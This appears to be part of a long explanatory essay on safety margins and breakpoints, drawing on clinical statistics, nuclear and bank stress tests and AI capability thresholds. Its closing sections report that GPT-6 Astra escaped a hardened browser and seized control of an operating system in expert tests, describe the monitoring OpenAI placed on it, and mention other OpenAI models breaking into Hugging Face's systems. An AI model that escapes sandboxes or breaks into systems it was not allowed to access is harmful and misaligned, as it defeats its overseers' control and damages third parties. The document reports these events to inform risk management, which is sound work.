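Some ways of varying δ cannot reveal a problem. If a fifth of the results in each group are missing, and the statistician makes them worse by the same amount in both groups, the changes cancel out and no value of δ alters the benefit. A two-way analysis avoids this by varying the two groups separately. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes how researchers on the evoke and evoke+ trials chose two-way analyses to look for combinations of departures that would change their conclusions.

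Some researchers commit in advance to acting on the result of this analysis. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, which tested treatments for the language disorder aphasia, states that the researchers will consider the trial's result equivocal if plausible values of δ can overturn it. Guidance from the FDA, the American medicines regulator, calls for more extensive sensitivity analysis when a method relies on many or strong assumptions. It adds that the method might not be acceptable for decision-making if the sponsor cannot fully investigate the effect of departures from those assumptions. The guidance is not binding, but it puts the burden of testing an assumption on the sponsor that wants to rely on it.

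### The E-value

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study people who chose their own treatment. People who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not in some way the researchers did not measure, and this difference, called a confounder, may explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value, which measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result away completely.

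Their main example is a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers had allowed for income and education but not for smoking. The most that an unmeasured confounder can inflate a risk ratio is a factor of

B = (a × b)/(a + b − 1)

where a is the largest factor by which the confounder raises the risk of death, and b is the largest factor by which it is more common in one feeding group than in the other. If smoking quadruples the risk and is twice as common among mothers who use formula, B is 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a risk ratio of 2.4, so smoking of that strength could not explain the result.

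The breakpoint is the point where B equals the observed ratio, RR. That gives one equation with two unknowns, and therefore a whole curve of breakpoints. VanderWeele and Ding pick a single point on it by setting a and b equal, which leads to

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 3.9, the E-value is about 7.3. A confounder that raised the risk 7.3-fold and was 7.3 times as common among formula-fed babies could explain the result, but one weaker in both respects could not. At the lower confidence limit of 1.8, the E-value is only 3.0.

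A single number is easy to report, but it leaves out the rest of the curve. When researchers know something about one of the two factors, fixing that factor and solving for the other is more informative. For example, if smoking quadruples the risk of death, it would have to be 117 times as common among formula users to account for the full 3.9, which is hardly possible, but only 2.5 times as common to bring the lower confidence limit down to 1. *The impossible confounder* takes a similar approach to the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, using a related condition. It varies the confounder's link with vaccination from 1.1 to 10 and calculates how strong its link with the disease would then have to be.

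A large amount of data does not guarantee a high E-value. In another of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia. The association was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the E-value was only 1.8, or 1.4 at the confidence limit. They consider a confounder of strength 1.4 quite believable.

### Comparing a breakpoint with what is known

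The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it contains no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are. Researchers have to supply that themselves. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined 87 papers that reported E-values and found that only 19 compared them with the strength of confounders to be expected in the field. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so the size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on their conclusions.

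In their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) agree that people misuse the measure. Among studies that dismissed confounding, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 at the confidence limit, so they had no margin to remove. VanderWeele and Mathur want researchers to name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of factors that they or others have measured, rather than use any universal cut-off between large and small E-values. They also suspect that researchers report E-values mostly when these are large, and argue that journals should require some form of sensitivity analysis.

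In their reply, they argue persuasively for how to use the number, but they also concede that a large E-value means little when several important confounders are missing. The equivalent check for the invented safeguard is to compare 45 days with the time people took to get round similar safeguards. If they usually took a month, the 4.5-fold margin is not very reassuring.

### Info-gap robustness

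The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory for cases where nobody can give a believable probability, or even a believable range, for the parameter. The analyst starts from the best estimate and considers increasingly large errors around it, without assigning them probabilities. The robustness of a decision is the largest error at which the outcome is still acceptable, whatever the direction of the error.

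For the safeguard, suppose the error is at most a fraction α of the best estimate, so that E lies between 90(1 − α) and 90(1 + α). The worst case is the lower end, which reaches the breakpoint of 45.2 days when α is 0.50, so the robustness is 50%. With a single input and a single crossing, robustness is the distance from the best estimate to the breakpoint, as a share of the best estimate.

Ben-Haim recommends looking at how robustness changes with the standard the decision has to meet. Robustness would be 67% if the accepted share were 5%, 13% if it were 1%, and zero if it were 0.67%, the share the developer expects. A developer that promises exactly its best estimate therefore leaves no room for error. Under the theory, the preferred option is the one that meets the required standard over the widest range of errors, even if another looks better at the best estimate.

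The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap analysis searches only around the estimate. If uncertainty is as severe as info-gap theorists suppose, the estimate may be badly wrong, and there is no reason to focus on the area around it. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers' skill lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with a best estimate of 5. Safeguard A is acceptable for skill levels from 3 to 7, and safeguard B is acceptable everywhere except between 6 and 6.5. Info-gap analysis ranks A above B because A tolerates an error of 2 in the estimate and B tolerates an error of only 1. Yet B is acceptable over 95% of the scale, compared with 40% for A.

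Defenders of the theory reply that it sets no limit on the size of the error, so the search can extend as far as necessary from the estimate. They also argue that the best estimate is a reasonable place to start when there is nothing better. The first point does not fully answer Sniedovich, because the search stops at the nearest failure and anything beyond it, such as B's good performance above 6.5 in the invented case, does not affect the result. The second point is stronger, but only if evidence supports the estimate. B is the better choice if the estimate of 5 is a guess, but if tests show that attackers' skill is between 3.5 and 6.5, A is better because it is acceptable throughout that range, while B fails at the top of it.

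When a single safeguard performs steadily worse as E falls, there is no second safe region to miss, but robustness still depends on the best estimate of E. If the developer lowers that estimate from 90 days to 60, robustness falls from 50% to 25%, while the breakpoint stays at 45 days.

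## How do nuclear and bank regulators stress-test a margin?

When a company looks for a breakpoint on its own, it chooses which input to vary, how far to vary it and how much caution to add. In nuclear power and banking, regulators make some of these choices and can act on the results. Nuclear regulators set limits on calculated physical quantities such as temperature. After the Fukushima accident, European regulators also asked operators what would happen in conditions worse than their plants were designed for. Bank supervisors test how much capital a bank would lose in a crisis.

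### The temperature limit for reactor fuel

If a large pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit breaks, water escapes and the fuel heats up until emergency cooling refills the core. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires American operators to show that the metal cladding around the fuel would get no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). Operators calculate the temperature for breaks of different sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, to make sure they cover the worst case.

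The NRC accepts two kinds of calculation. In the first, which is deliberately pessimistic, the operator uses a model with features that the NRC prescribes in an appendix to its regulations, and compares the calculated cladding temperature with the limit. The result is probably too high, but the calculation doesn't show by how much. In the second, known as "best estimate plus uncertainty", the operator uses a realistic model, compares it with experiments, estimates the uncertainty in the method and its inputs, and shows a high probability that the temperature stays within the limit. The regulation gives no figure for "high", but analysts commonly use 95%. For example, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the requirement as a probability of at least 95% that the cladding does not exceed 1,200°C.

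Suppose the pessimistic model gives 2,150°F for a plant with a limit of 2,200°F, while the realistic model gives a best estimate of 1,800°F and a 95% chance of staying below 2,050°F. The margin for the same plant is 50°F by the first method and 150°F by the second. According to *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, the nuclear industry relies on realistic analysis to justify higher power and longer fuel cycles, so a better calculation can lead operators to run a reactor closer to its limit.

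Operators must also estimate how each error they find in the model, and each change they make to it, affects the peak temperature. If the difference is more than 50°F, they must report it to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. They add up the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so if one correction adds 30°F and another subtracts 30°F, they must report a change of 60°F even though the calculated temperature, and so the margin, stays the same. This makes sense because two large corrections are evidence that the model is less accurate than the operator thought.

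### Why 59 runs are enough

To use the realistic method, an operator needs to know how the peak temperature varies when many inputs vary at once. One way is to run the model thousands of times, drawing random values for all the inputs each time. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* explains that this was impractical with complex accident models, at least in the past. The industry turned instead to a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which needs only 59 runs.

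Let q be the 95th percentile of the peak temperature, the value that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows q, but a single random run has a 95% chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below q is 0.95^n. The chance that the hottest run is at or above q is therefore

1 − 0.95^n

The chance that at least one of 58 random runs falls among the hottest 5% of all possible runs is 94.9%, and with 59 runs it is 95.2%. An analyst can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would be no hotter than the hottest of the 59, which engineers call a 95/95 statement. If that temperature is below 2,200°F, the plant passes. The required number of runs is 59 whether there are five uncertain inputs or 50, and whatever the shape of the temperature's distribution. With 90 runs, the confidence rises to 99%.

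The method's answer is usually too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried it on a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true 95th percentile is 1.645, but the method gave 2.313, which is roughly the 99th percentile. Analysts can reduce the excess by doing more runs, for instance by taking the third-hottest result of 124. *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method* reports that even this version gave a result nearly 100°C (180°F) above the true 95th percentile for one reactor design. The paper concludes that computers are now fast enough to do the full set of random runs instead.

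An analyst cannot count on the excess, though. In about 1 in 20 sets of 59 runs, even the hottest run is below q, and the analyst cannot tell from the results which sets these are. If an analyst runs two sets and reports the lower maximum, the chance of reporting a temperature below q rises from 4.8% to 9.5%. A regulator therefore needs to know how many sets the analyst ran.

The 95% confidence also depends on drawing the inputs from the right distributions. Suppose, in another invented example, that the peak temperature rises linearly with one uncertain input and is normally distributed, with a mean of 1,800°F and a standard deviation of 150°F. The hottest of 59 runs will typically be about 2,150°F, so the plant passes the 2,200°F limit. But if the input really varies twice as much as the analyst assumed, the true 95th percentile is about 2,290°F. It exceeds the limit once the input's standard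 deviation is about 62% larger than assumed. More runs would not reveal the error, because every run draws from the same wrong distribution.

Nuclear engineers can use experiments to support their distributions and check the model itself, but people disagree about what the experiments show. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the NRC denied two petitions from Mark Leyse, who argued that tests on bundles of fuel rods showed the regulator's cooling rules were not cautious enough.

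No model of harm from AI has comparable evidence behind it. A developer could apply Wilks's method correctly to the misuse model of Clymer and colleagues and still know little about the real risk, because the 95% figure would reflect only the beliefs of the experts who supplied the inputs.

### How Fukushima lost its power

A 95/95 statement covers only the accidents that analysts choose to calculate. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that safety analyses for the Japanese plant, where three reactors melted down in March 2011, had not identified the danger from flooding. But TEPCO, the plant's operator, had several estimates of how high a tsunami could be.

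| Basis | Height of tsunami |
|---|---|
| Original design, from a tsunami in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| Maximum for the plant's seawalls | 5.5 m |
| TEPCO's estimate in 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | about 15 m |
| Largest wave on 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

The original figure came from the highest water recorded at a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile. The designers treated the lack of records of large tsunamis from the sea floor just off the plant as support for the low figure. In response to the 2009 estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of some cooling pumps. The trial calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast, where the standard Japanese method assumed none would occur. It predicted that water would flood the main buildings.

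The flood height was therefore a key parameter at least two years before the accident, and TEPCO had calculated a value well beyond the breakpoint. TEPCO and the regulator, NISA, decided that the result needed more study. This was reasonable for a disputed calculation, whose method experts were still reviewing in March 2011. But neither organisation took interim measures to protect the plant, such as keeping water away from the emergency generators. A cheap temporary measure can be worth taking while experts disagree about whether an input could be beyond its breakpoint, even if the value later turns out to be wrong.

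On 11 March, the earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The first wave, 4–5 metres high, did not get past the seawalls. The second flooded the site about ten minutes later. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators kept running, and it was in a separate building on higher ground. Two others seem to have escaped damage, but water ruined the basement switchgear that connected them.

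The reactors also had batteries, which gave operators eight hours to restore mains or generator power if both failed. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood reached the batteries or their connections too, and the units lost battery power within 10 to 15 minutes. The eight-hour margin had depended on the batteries staying dry. Operators at Units 1 and 2 could no longer tell how much water was in the reactors, and restoring outside power to those units took nine days.

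The plant's defenses failed abruptly because the same flood disabled almost all the backups. Thirteen generators protect a plant well if they fail independently, but much less if most of them fail at the same flood height.

A generous margin for one hazard does not help with another. The shaking at five of the six Fukushima Daiichi reactors was significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it caused notable damage to safety equipment. The designers had been much more cautious about earthquakes than about floods.

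### The European stress tests

Within two weeks of the Fukushima accident, the European Council asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, organised it with the European Commission as a series of stress tests. The tests covered more than 140 reactors in the EU, and Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Operators did the calculations, national regulators reviewed them, and more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the national reports.

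FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), the Belgian regulator's version of the European text with terrorist attacks added, requires operators to assume that protective measures fail one after another, however improbable this is. Without having to estimate how likely a disaster is, operators then identify the cliff edges, such as the point at which water comes over a dike or the batteries run out.

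For a loss of power, operators had to state how long the batteries would last, how long the site could manage without help before serious fuel damage became unavoidable, and how long it would take to connect other equipment. They had to assume that no heavy equipment would arrive for 72 hours and no portable equipment for 24, and that one event would disable every reactor on a site if it plausibly could.

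The result is a time margin. Suppose a plant's batteries last eight hours and fuel damage becomes unavoidable four hours later. A portable generator that arrives after 24 hours is 12 hours too late. If a generator is already on site and staff can connect it in three hours, the margin is nine hours.

For floods, ENSREG wanted operators to raise the assumed water level step by step and judge at each step whether the plant was still acceptable and what would improve it. Analysts use the same kind of sweep to find a breakpoint.

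ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) concludes that the work on lost power and cooling generally followed the instructions, but that very few countries had worked out the cliff edges for natural hazards. Only a small number had raised the assumed flood level in steps. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries had used neither of the two established methods of measuring a margin. Most simply claimed that margins existed, and the reviewers pointed out that this gave no basis for choosing improvements.

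Operators had only from June to October 2011 to do the work. National regulators had generally not required them to calculate margins beyond the design conditions, so many had no existing analysis to draw on. Some countries argued that they did not need to look for flooding cliff edges, but the reviewers accepted this only where local geography made flooding practically impossible.

The tests led operators and regulators to decide on or consider extra mobile equipment, fixed equipment that could survive extreme conditions, better accident procedures and more training. The reviewers recommended that countries reassess natural hazards at least every ten years, and that European regulators write common guidance on margins and cliff edges. Countries drew up action plans, and ENSREG tracks their progress through reports, usually published every two years.

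Most national reports identified worthwhile improvements without finding the cliff edges. They could do so because some improvements, such as a portable pump, help in many kinds of flood. But an operator that doesn't know where the cliff edge is can't tell how much a new pump has increased the margin, or whether a higher wall would have increased it more.

Greenpeace (2012) objected that the tests left out ageing and design faults. The criticism is fair, although Greenpeace is a campaign group with an interest in finding fault. The tests varied the flood or the loss of power, and largely relied on earlier licensing work for evidence that the safety equipment would perform as designed. If a seal or a pump has deteriorated unnoticed, the true breakpoint is lower than the calculated one.

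### Stress tests for banks

A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Supervisors usually measure it with the CET1 ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its risk-weighted assets. The safety margin is the amount by which this ratio exceeds the required minimum.

In an ordinary supervisory stress test, the supervisor chooses a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Models turn the scenario into loan losses and lower income, and then into a new capital ratio. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority run such a test across the EU every two years. They add cautious rules, including caps and floors on some results and an assumption that banks' balance sheets stay the same.

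A reverse stress test starts with a loss and works back to the events that could cause it. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a test of 110 banks, each of which had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 16% to 13%. The ECB based this target on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, when a country's banking sector lost capital in a given year, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

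The ECB wanted the scenario that mattered most for each bank, which was not necessarily the most likely one. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide help beyond what they had already approved. The most common triggers included military conflict, supply disruptions, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. This variety helps because a single official scenario may miss the weak point of a bank with an unusual business.

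Whether a 3-point loss takes a bank below its minimum depends on how far above it the bank starts. A bank that starts 5 points above would still have 2 points left, but one that starts 2 points above would fall below the minimum before it reached the ECB's target. To find its own breakpoint, each bank would have to start from the loss that would use up its margin.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose 3 points. These banks may have been safer, but the ECB warns that their models may instead respond too little to bad conditions. In any field, a distant breakpoint can mean either that the system is safe or that the model is not sensitive enough. A supervisor can look for signs of an insensitive model by checking whether the intermediate results make sense. In some banks' calculations, the economy had an unusually small effect on income or loan losses, or even an effect in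 the wrong direction, with loan losses falling.

The ECB also doubted some of the actions banks planned to take in a crisis. 59% of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends, and 40% planned to sell portfolios or other assets. A bank can sell assets fairly easily on its own, but less easily when many others are selling too. A model of one bank leaves out this feedback, which Taleb and colleagues described.

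Several banks also assumed that they could lose a great deal of capital without losing much access to cash. The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares assets it can quickly turn into cash with the cash it may have to pay out over 30 days, fell only from 186% to 163%, still above the required minimum of 100%. In past crises, capital losses and cash shortages have tended to occur together, because people are more likely to withdraw money from a bank that has lost capital.

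The ECB does not use the size of a bank's results to set the bank's capital guidance. However, supervisors may consider weaknesses in the bank's analysis when they assess how well it is run, which could raise the capital it must hold. Banks therefore have some reason to do the analysis well and less reason to choose a scenario that makes them look strong.

### When the test varies the wrong input

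A bank can pass a severe test that varies the wrong input. Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital and €40 billion of long-term bonds. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about 6% of their value, or €2.4 billion, because investors can buy new bonds that pay more. When rates fall by a point, the bonds gain about as much.

| Scenario | Loan losses | Change in value of bonds | Capital left |
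|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, rates fall by 1 point | €3 billion | +€2.4 billion | €7.4 billion |
| No recession, rates rise by 3 points | none | −€7.2 billion | €0.8 billion |

A supervisor who tests only the recession will conclude that the bank is very safe. Testing a worse recession reveals little more if rates also fall further, since each extra point adds another €2.4 billion to the value of the bonds. The key parameter is the rise in interest rates, and its breakpoint is about 3.3 points. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed in March 2023 after higher rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

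For other banks, falling rates are the greater danger. In the ECB's exercise, some banks' scenarios had rising rates and others had falling rates, and lower interest income was a common cause of losses when rates fell. If a supervisor sets one scenario for every bank, it will therefore be too mild for some of them, whichever direction rates move. Testing both directions would reveal the invented bank's problem with little extra work.

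A reverse stress test should also find it, but only if the bank's model includes the fall in the value of its bonds. Accounting rules often let a bank record bonds at roughly their original value if it intends to hold them until they are repaid. A model based on those accounts shows no loss from higher rates until depositors withdraw so much money that the bank has to sell the bonds.

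## What if the threshold itself is uncertain?

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors measure margins against a fixed number, such as 2,200°F or a minimum capital ratio. AI developers mostly have no such number. They describe a level of capability in words, and experts disagree about how capable a model has to be before it causes serious harm. The threshold is then uncertain as well as the estimate, and an error in either can remove the margin.

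### The reliability index

Structural engineers have a similar problem, because they know neither the load on a beam nor its strength exactly. They often describe the margin with the reliability index:

β = (mean threshold − mean estimate) / √(σ_T² + σ_g²)

where σ_T and σ_g are the standard deviations of the threshold and the estimate. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the difference between them is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. The chance that the true value is over the true threshold is then the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean.

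In an invented example, a model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous capability and the threshold is 100.

| Standard deviation of estimate | Standard deviation of threshold | β | Chance of being over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.23% |

The margin is 40 points in every row, but uncertainty about the threshold makes a crossing more than a thousand times as likely. Measuring the model perfectly would only reduce the chance of a crossing from 3.7% to 2.3%, whereas halving the uncertainty about the threshold would reduce it to 0.23%. A developer in this position should therefore use its next month of work to find out where harm begins.

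The 3.7% figure assumes that the two errors are normally distributed and independent. Without normality, the chance could be as high as 24%, by Cantelli's inequality. The errors may also be correlated. Optimistic experts may both underrate the model and set the threshold too high, and a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance to 6.5%. But if a faulty test understates every score, including the human expert scores used to set the threshold, the errors partly cancel, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers the chance to 1.0%.

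### Why AI thresholds are uncertain

Some older industries state acceptable risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Because there is a hundredfold gap between these two limits, the British regulator doesn't have to draw a sharp line between safe and unsafe.

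The level of capability that the world can tolerate depends on conditions outside the model, which capability thresholds leave out. That level rises, for example, if defenders learn to repair software faster. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a performance test at all.

Vague wording adds further uncertainty. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published and found that they often used words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without clearly defining them. Microsoft's threshold, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill, and Google's to "sufficient uplift". Suppose a test shows that a model doubles the success rate of attackers of low to medium skill. A reviewer who thinks "meaningful" starts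 at a 50% increase will conclude that the model is over the threshold, while one who thinks it starts at a threefold increase will see a comfortable margin.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise the companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities, and for often leaving it unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert. A few companies have been more exact. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert's cost of carrying out certain attacks, and Meta refers to software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

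A developer can define "meaningful" by choosing a number, but this does not establish where serious harm begins. Attacks might already do intolerable damage when they are five times cheaper, in which case a tenfold threshold would be too high.

To find the right number, someone has to connect test scores to harm, and at present this is largely a matter of expert judgment. According to *Open Problems*, developers have little guidance on how to feed test results into a wider model of risk. Most tests examine a model in isolation, while real attacks involve people, tools and defenders who react. More realistic studies are slow and expensive, and in fields such as weapons they can be a security risk themselves. (The test scores have errors of their own, which add to σ_g.)

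Many developers also define the threshold in terms of marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds to a chosen baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model, and the result depends on which one the developer picks. If the baseline is the latest model, it changes with each release. If a company lets each model pose up to 10% more risk than the previous one, the risk could reach 2.1 times the original level after eight releases without any release breaking the rule. European transport regulators use a stricter rule, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Applied consistently, that keeps the permitted risk from rising.

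*Open Problems* assigns questions to the people best placed to answer them and deliberately offers no solutions. For example, it asks developers, standards bodies and affected members of the public how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm. It also describes methods from other fields, including robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use to test each policy option across many plausible futures. Planners can use this method without first agreeing on a threshold, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

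### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose that developers estimate the probability of intolerable harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. The developer assigns probabilities to the facts at the start of the diagram and states how the later ones depend on them. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

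A very small invented network starts with a 30% chance that a model can automate a certain attack and a 40% chance that defenders are slow to repair the relevant flaws. Experts judge the chance of intolerable harm in each of the four combinations.

| | Fast repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model cannot automate the attack | 1% | 5% |
| Model can automate the attack | 10% | 50% |

The overall chance of intolerable harm is 9.6%. If the developer accepts up to 15%, it has a margin. If tests then establish that the model can automate the attack, the chance rises to 26% and the margin is gone. But if the developer also learns that defenders repair flaws quickly, the chance is only 10%, so whether this capability puts the risk over the limit depends on the defenders.

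Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the starting probabilities to see which has the greatest effect, and using the results to set intermediate limits. In this example, the margin disappears when the chance that the model can automate the attack reaches 53%, so the developer might plan to strengthen its safeguards at 40%. The developer can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome. If intolerable harm occurred, there would be an 81% chance that the model had been able to automate the attack.

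The network's probabilities are hard to estimate because data on cyberattacks that use AI are scarce. Experts would have to supply many of them, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts often disagree about how severe these threats are. Security companies' reports could help, but some may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products. Yes-or-no nodes leave out partial successes, and someone has to keep revising the network's structure as attackers change their methods. There is also no set of known intolerable harms to check the network against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the network would have predicted real incidents from the information available beforehand.

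A network of this kind therefore moves much of the uncertainty about the threshold into figures such as the 50% in the table, which reviewers can see and dispute. That is better than arguing about the word "meaningful". Somebody still has to choose the 15% limit, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a decision for society rather than a statistical question.

### Precautionary classification as a decision rule

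Developers have to decide what to do with a model before anyone has settled these questions. One option is to treat it as over the threshold unless they have good evidence that it isn't.

Suppose strong safeguards cost K, and a model that is over the threshold would cause damage L without them. If the safeguards prevent all of that damage, they reduce the expected cost whenever

p > K/L

where p is the chance that the model is over the threshold. If the damage would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the cut-off is 1%. In the earlier example, the developer should add the safeguards when the chance is 3.7%, but not when it is 0.003%. If the safeguards prevent only half of the damage, the cut-off doubles to 2%.

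Most alarms under this rule may be false. If 100 models each have a 3.7% chance of being over the threshold, about 96 of them would not need the safeguards. The developer would still be right to add safeguards to all 100, so a false alarm does not by itself show that the rule is too cautious.

The rule also lowers the score at which a developer has to add the safeguards. With a cut-off of 1%, a model can score up to 77 without them if the threshold is known to be exactly 100, but only 48 if the threshold has a standard deviation of 20. Removing that uncertainty would let the developer's model score up to 29 points higher without the safeguards, which gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for research on the threshold.

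### Two cases: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic applied a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough before it could use the lower standard.

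Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was also more concerning, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not show that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4, and reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if they proved unnecessary.

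OpenAI took a similar step on 7 August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model is at this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them
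- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its assessment of Astra on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the assessment was preliminary and not yet a classification. OpenAI still paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions, including during training.

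OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

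This is strong evidence of capability, stronger than anything Anthropic reported about Opus 4, but matching it to the threshold still took judgment. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. A stricter reader might have waited for more examples, but waiting would have been a poor choice under the decision rule, because the chance that Astra was over the threshold was already clearly far above any sensible cut-off.

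When announcing its precautions, neither company said how small a chance it would treat as ruling out the threshold. Without that figure, outsiders cannot check whether a company applies the rule consistently. A company under commercial pressure could decide that a 5% chance was low enough for one model after taking precautions at a 2% chance for another. The rule also depends on how well the company tests its models. An honest developer with weak tests will rule out very little and raise many false alarms, while a less careful one may treat the lack of evidence as reassurance.

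### What false alarms cost

Unnecessary precautions affect users, the developer and sometimes safety. Anthropic protected Opus 4 with classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. It expected that they would inevitably block some requests wrongly, but only in a narrow range of traffic, and reported a moderate increase in computing costs. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

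OpenAI expected more disruption and warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. Some of the blocked work would be defensive, and if the safeguards keep a security team from finding a flaw before criminals do, they cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent.

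OpenAI also held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. The classification did not cause all of this delay and extra computing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also cites an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI would have needed much of the monitoring even if Astra had turned out to be below Critical.

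Preparing beforehand can make a false alarm less disruptive. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the next one would need them. OpenAI had to pause some work on Astra while it strengthened its controls. In the decision rule, preparation lowers K, so it is worth acting on a smaller chance of harm.

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

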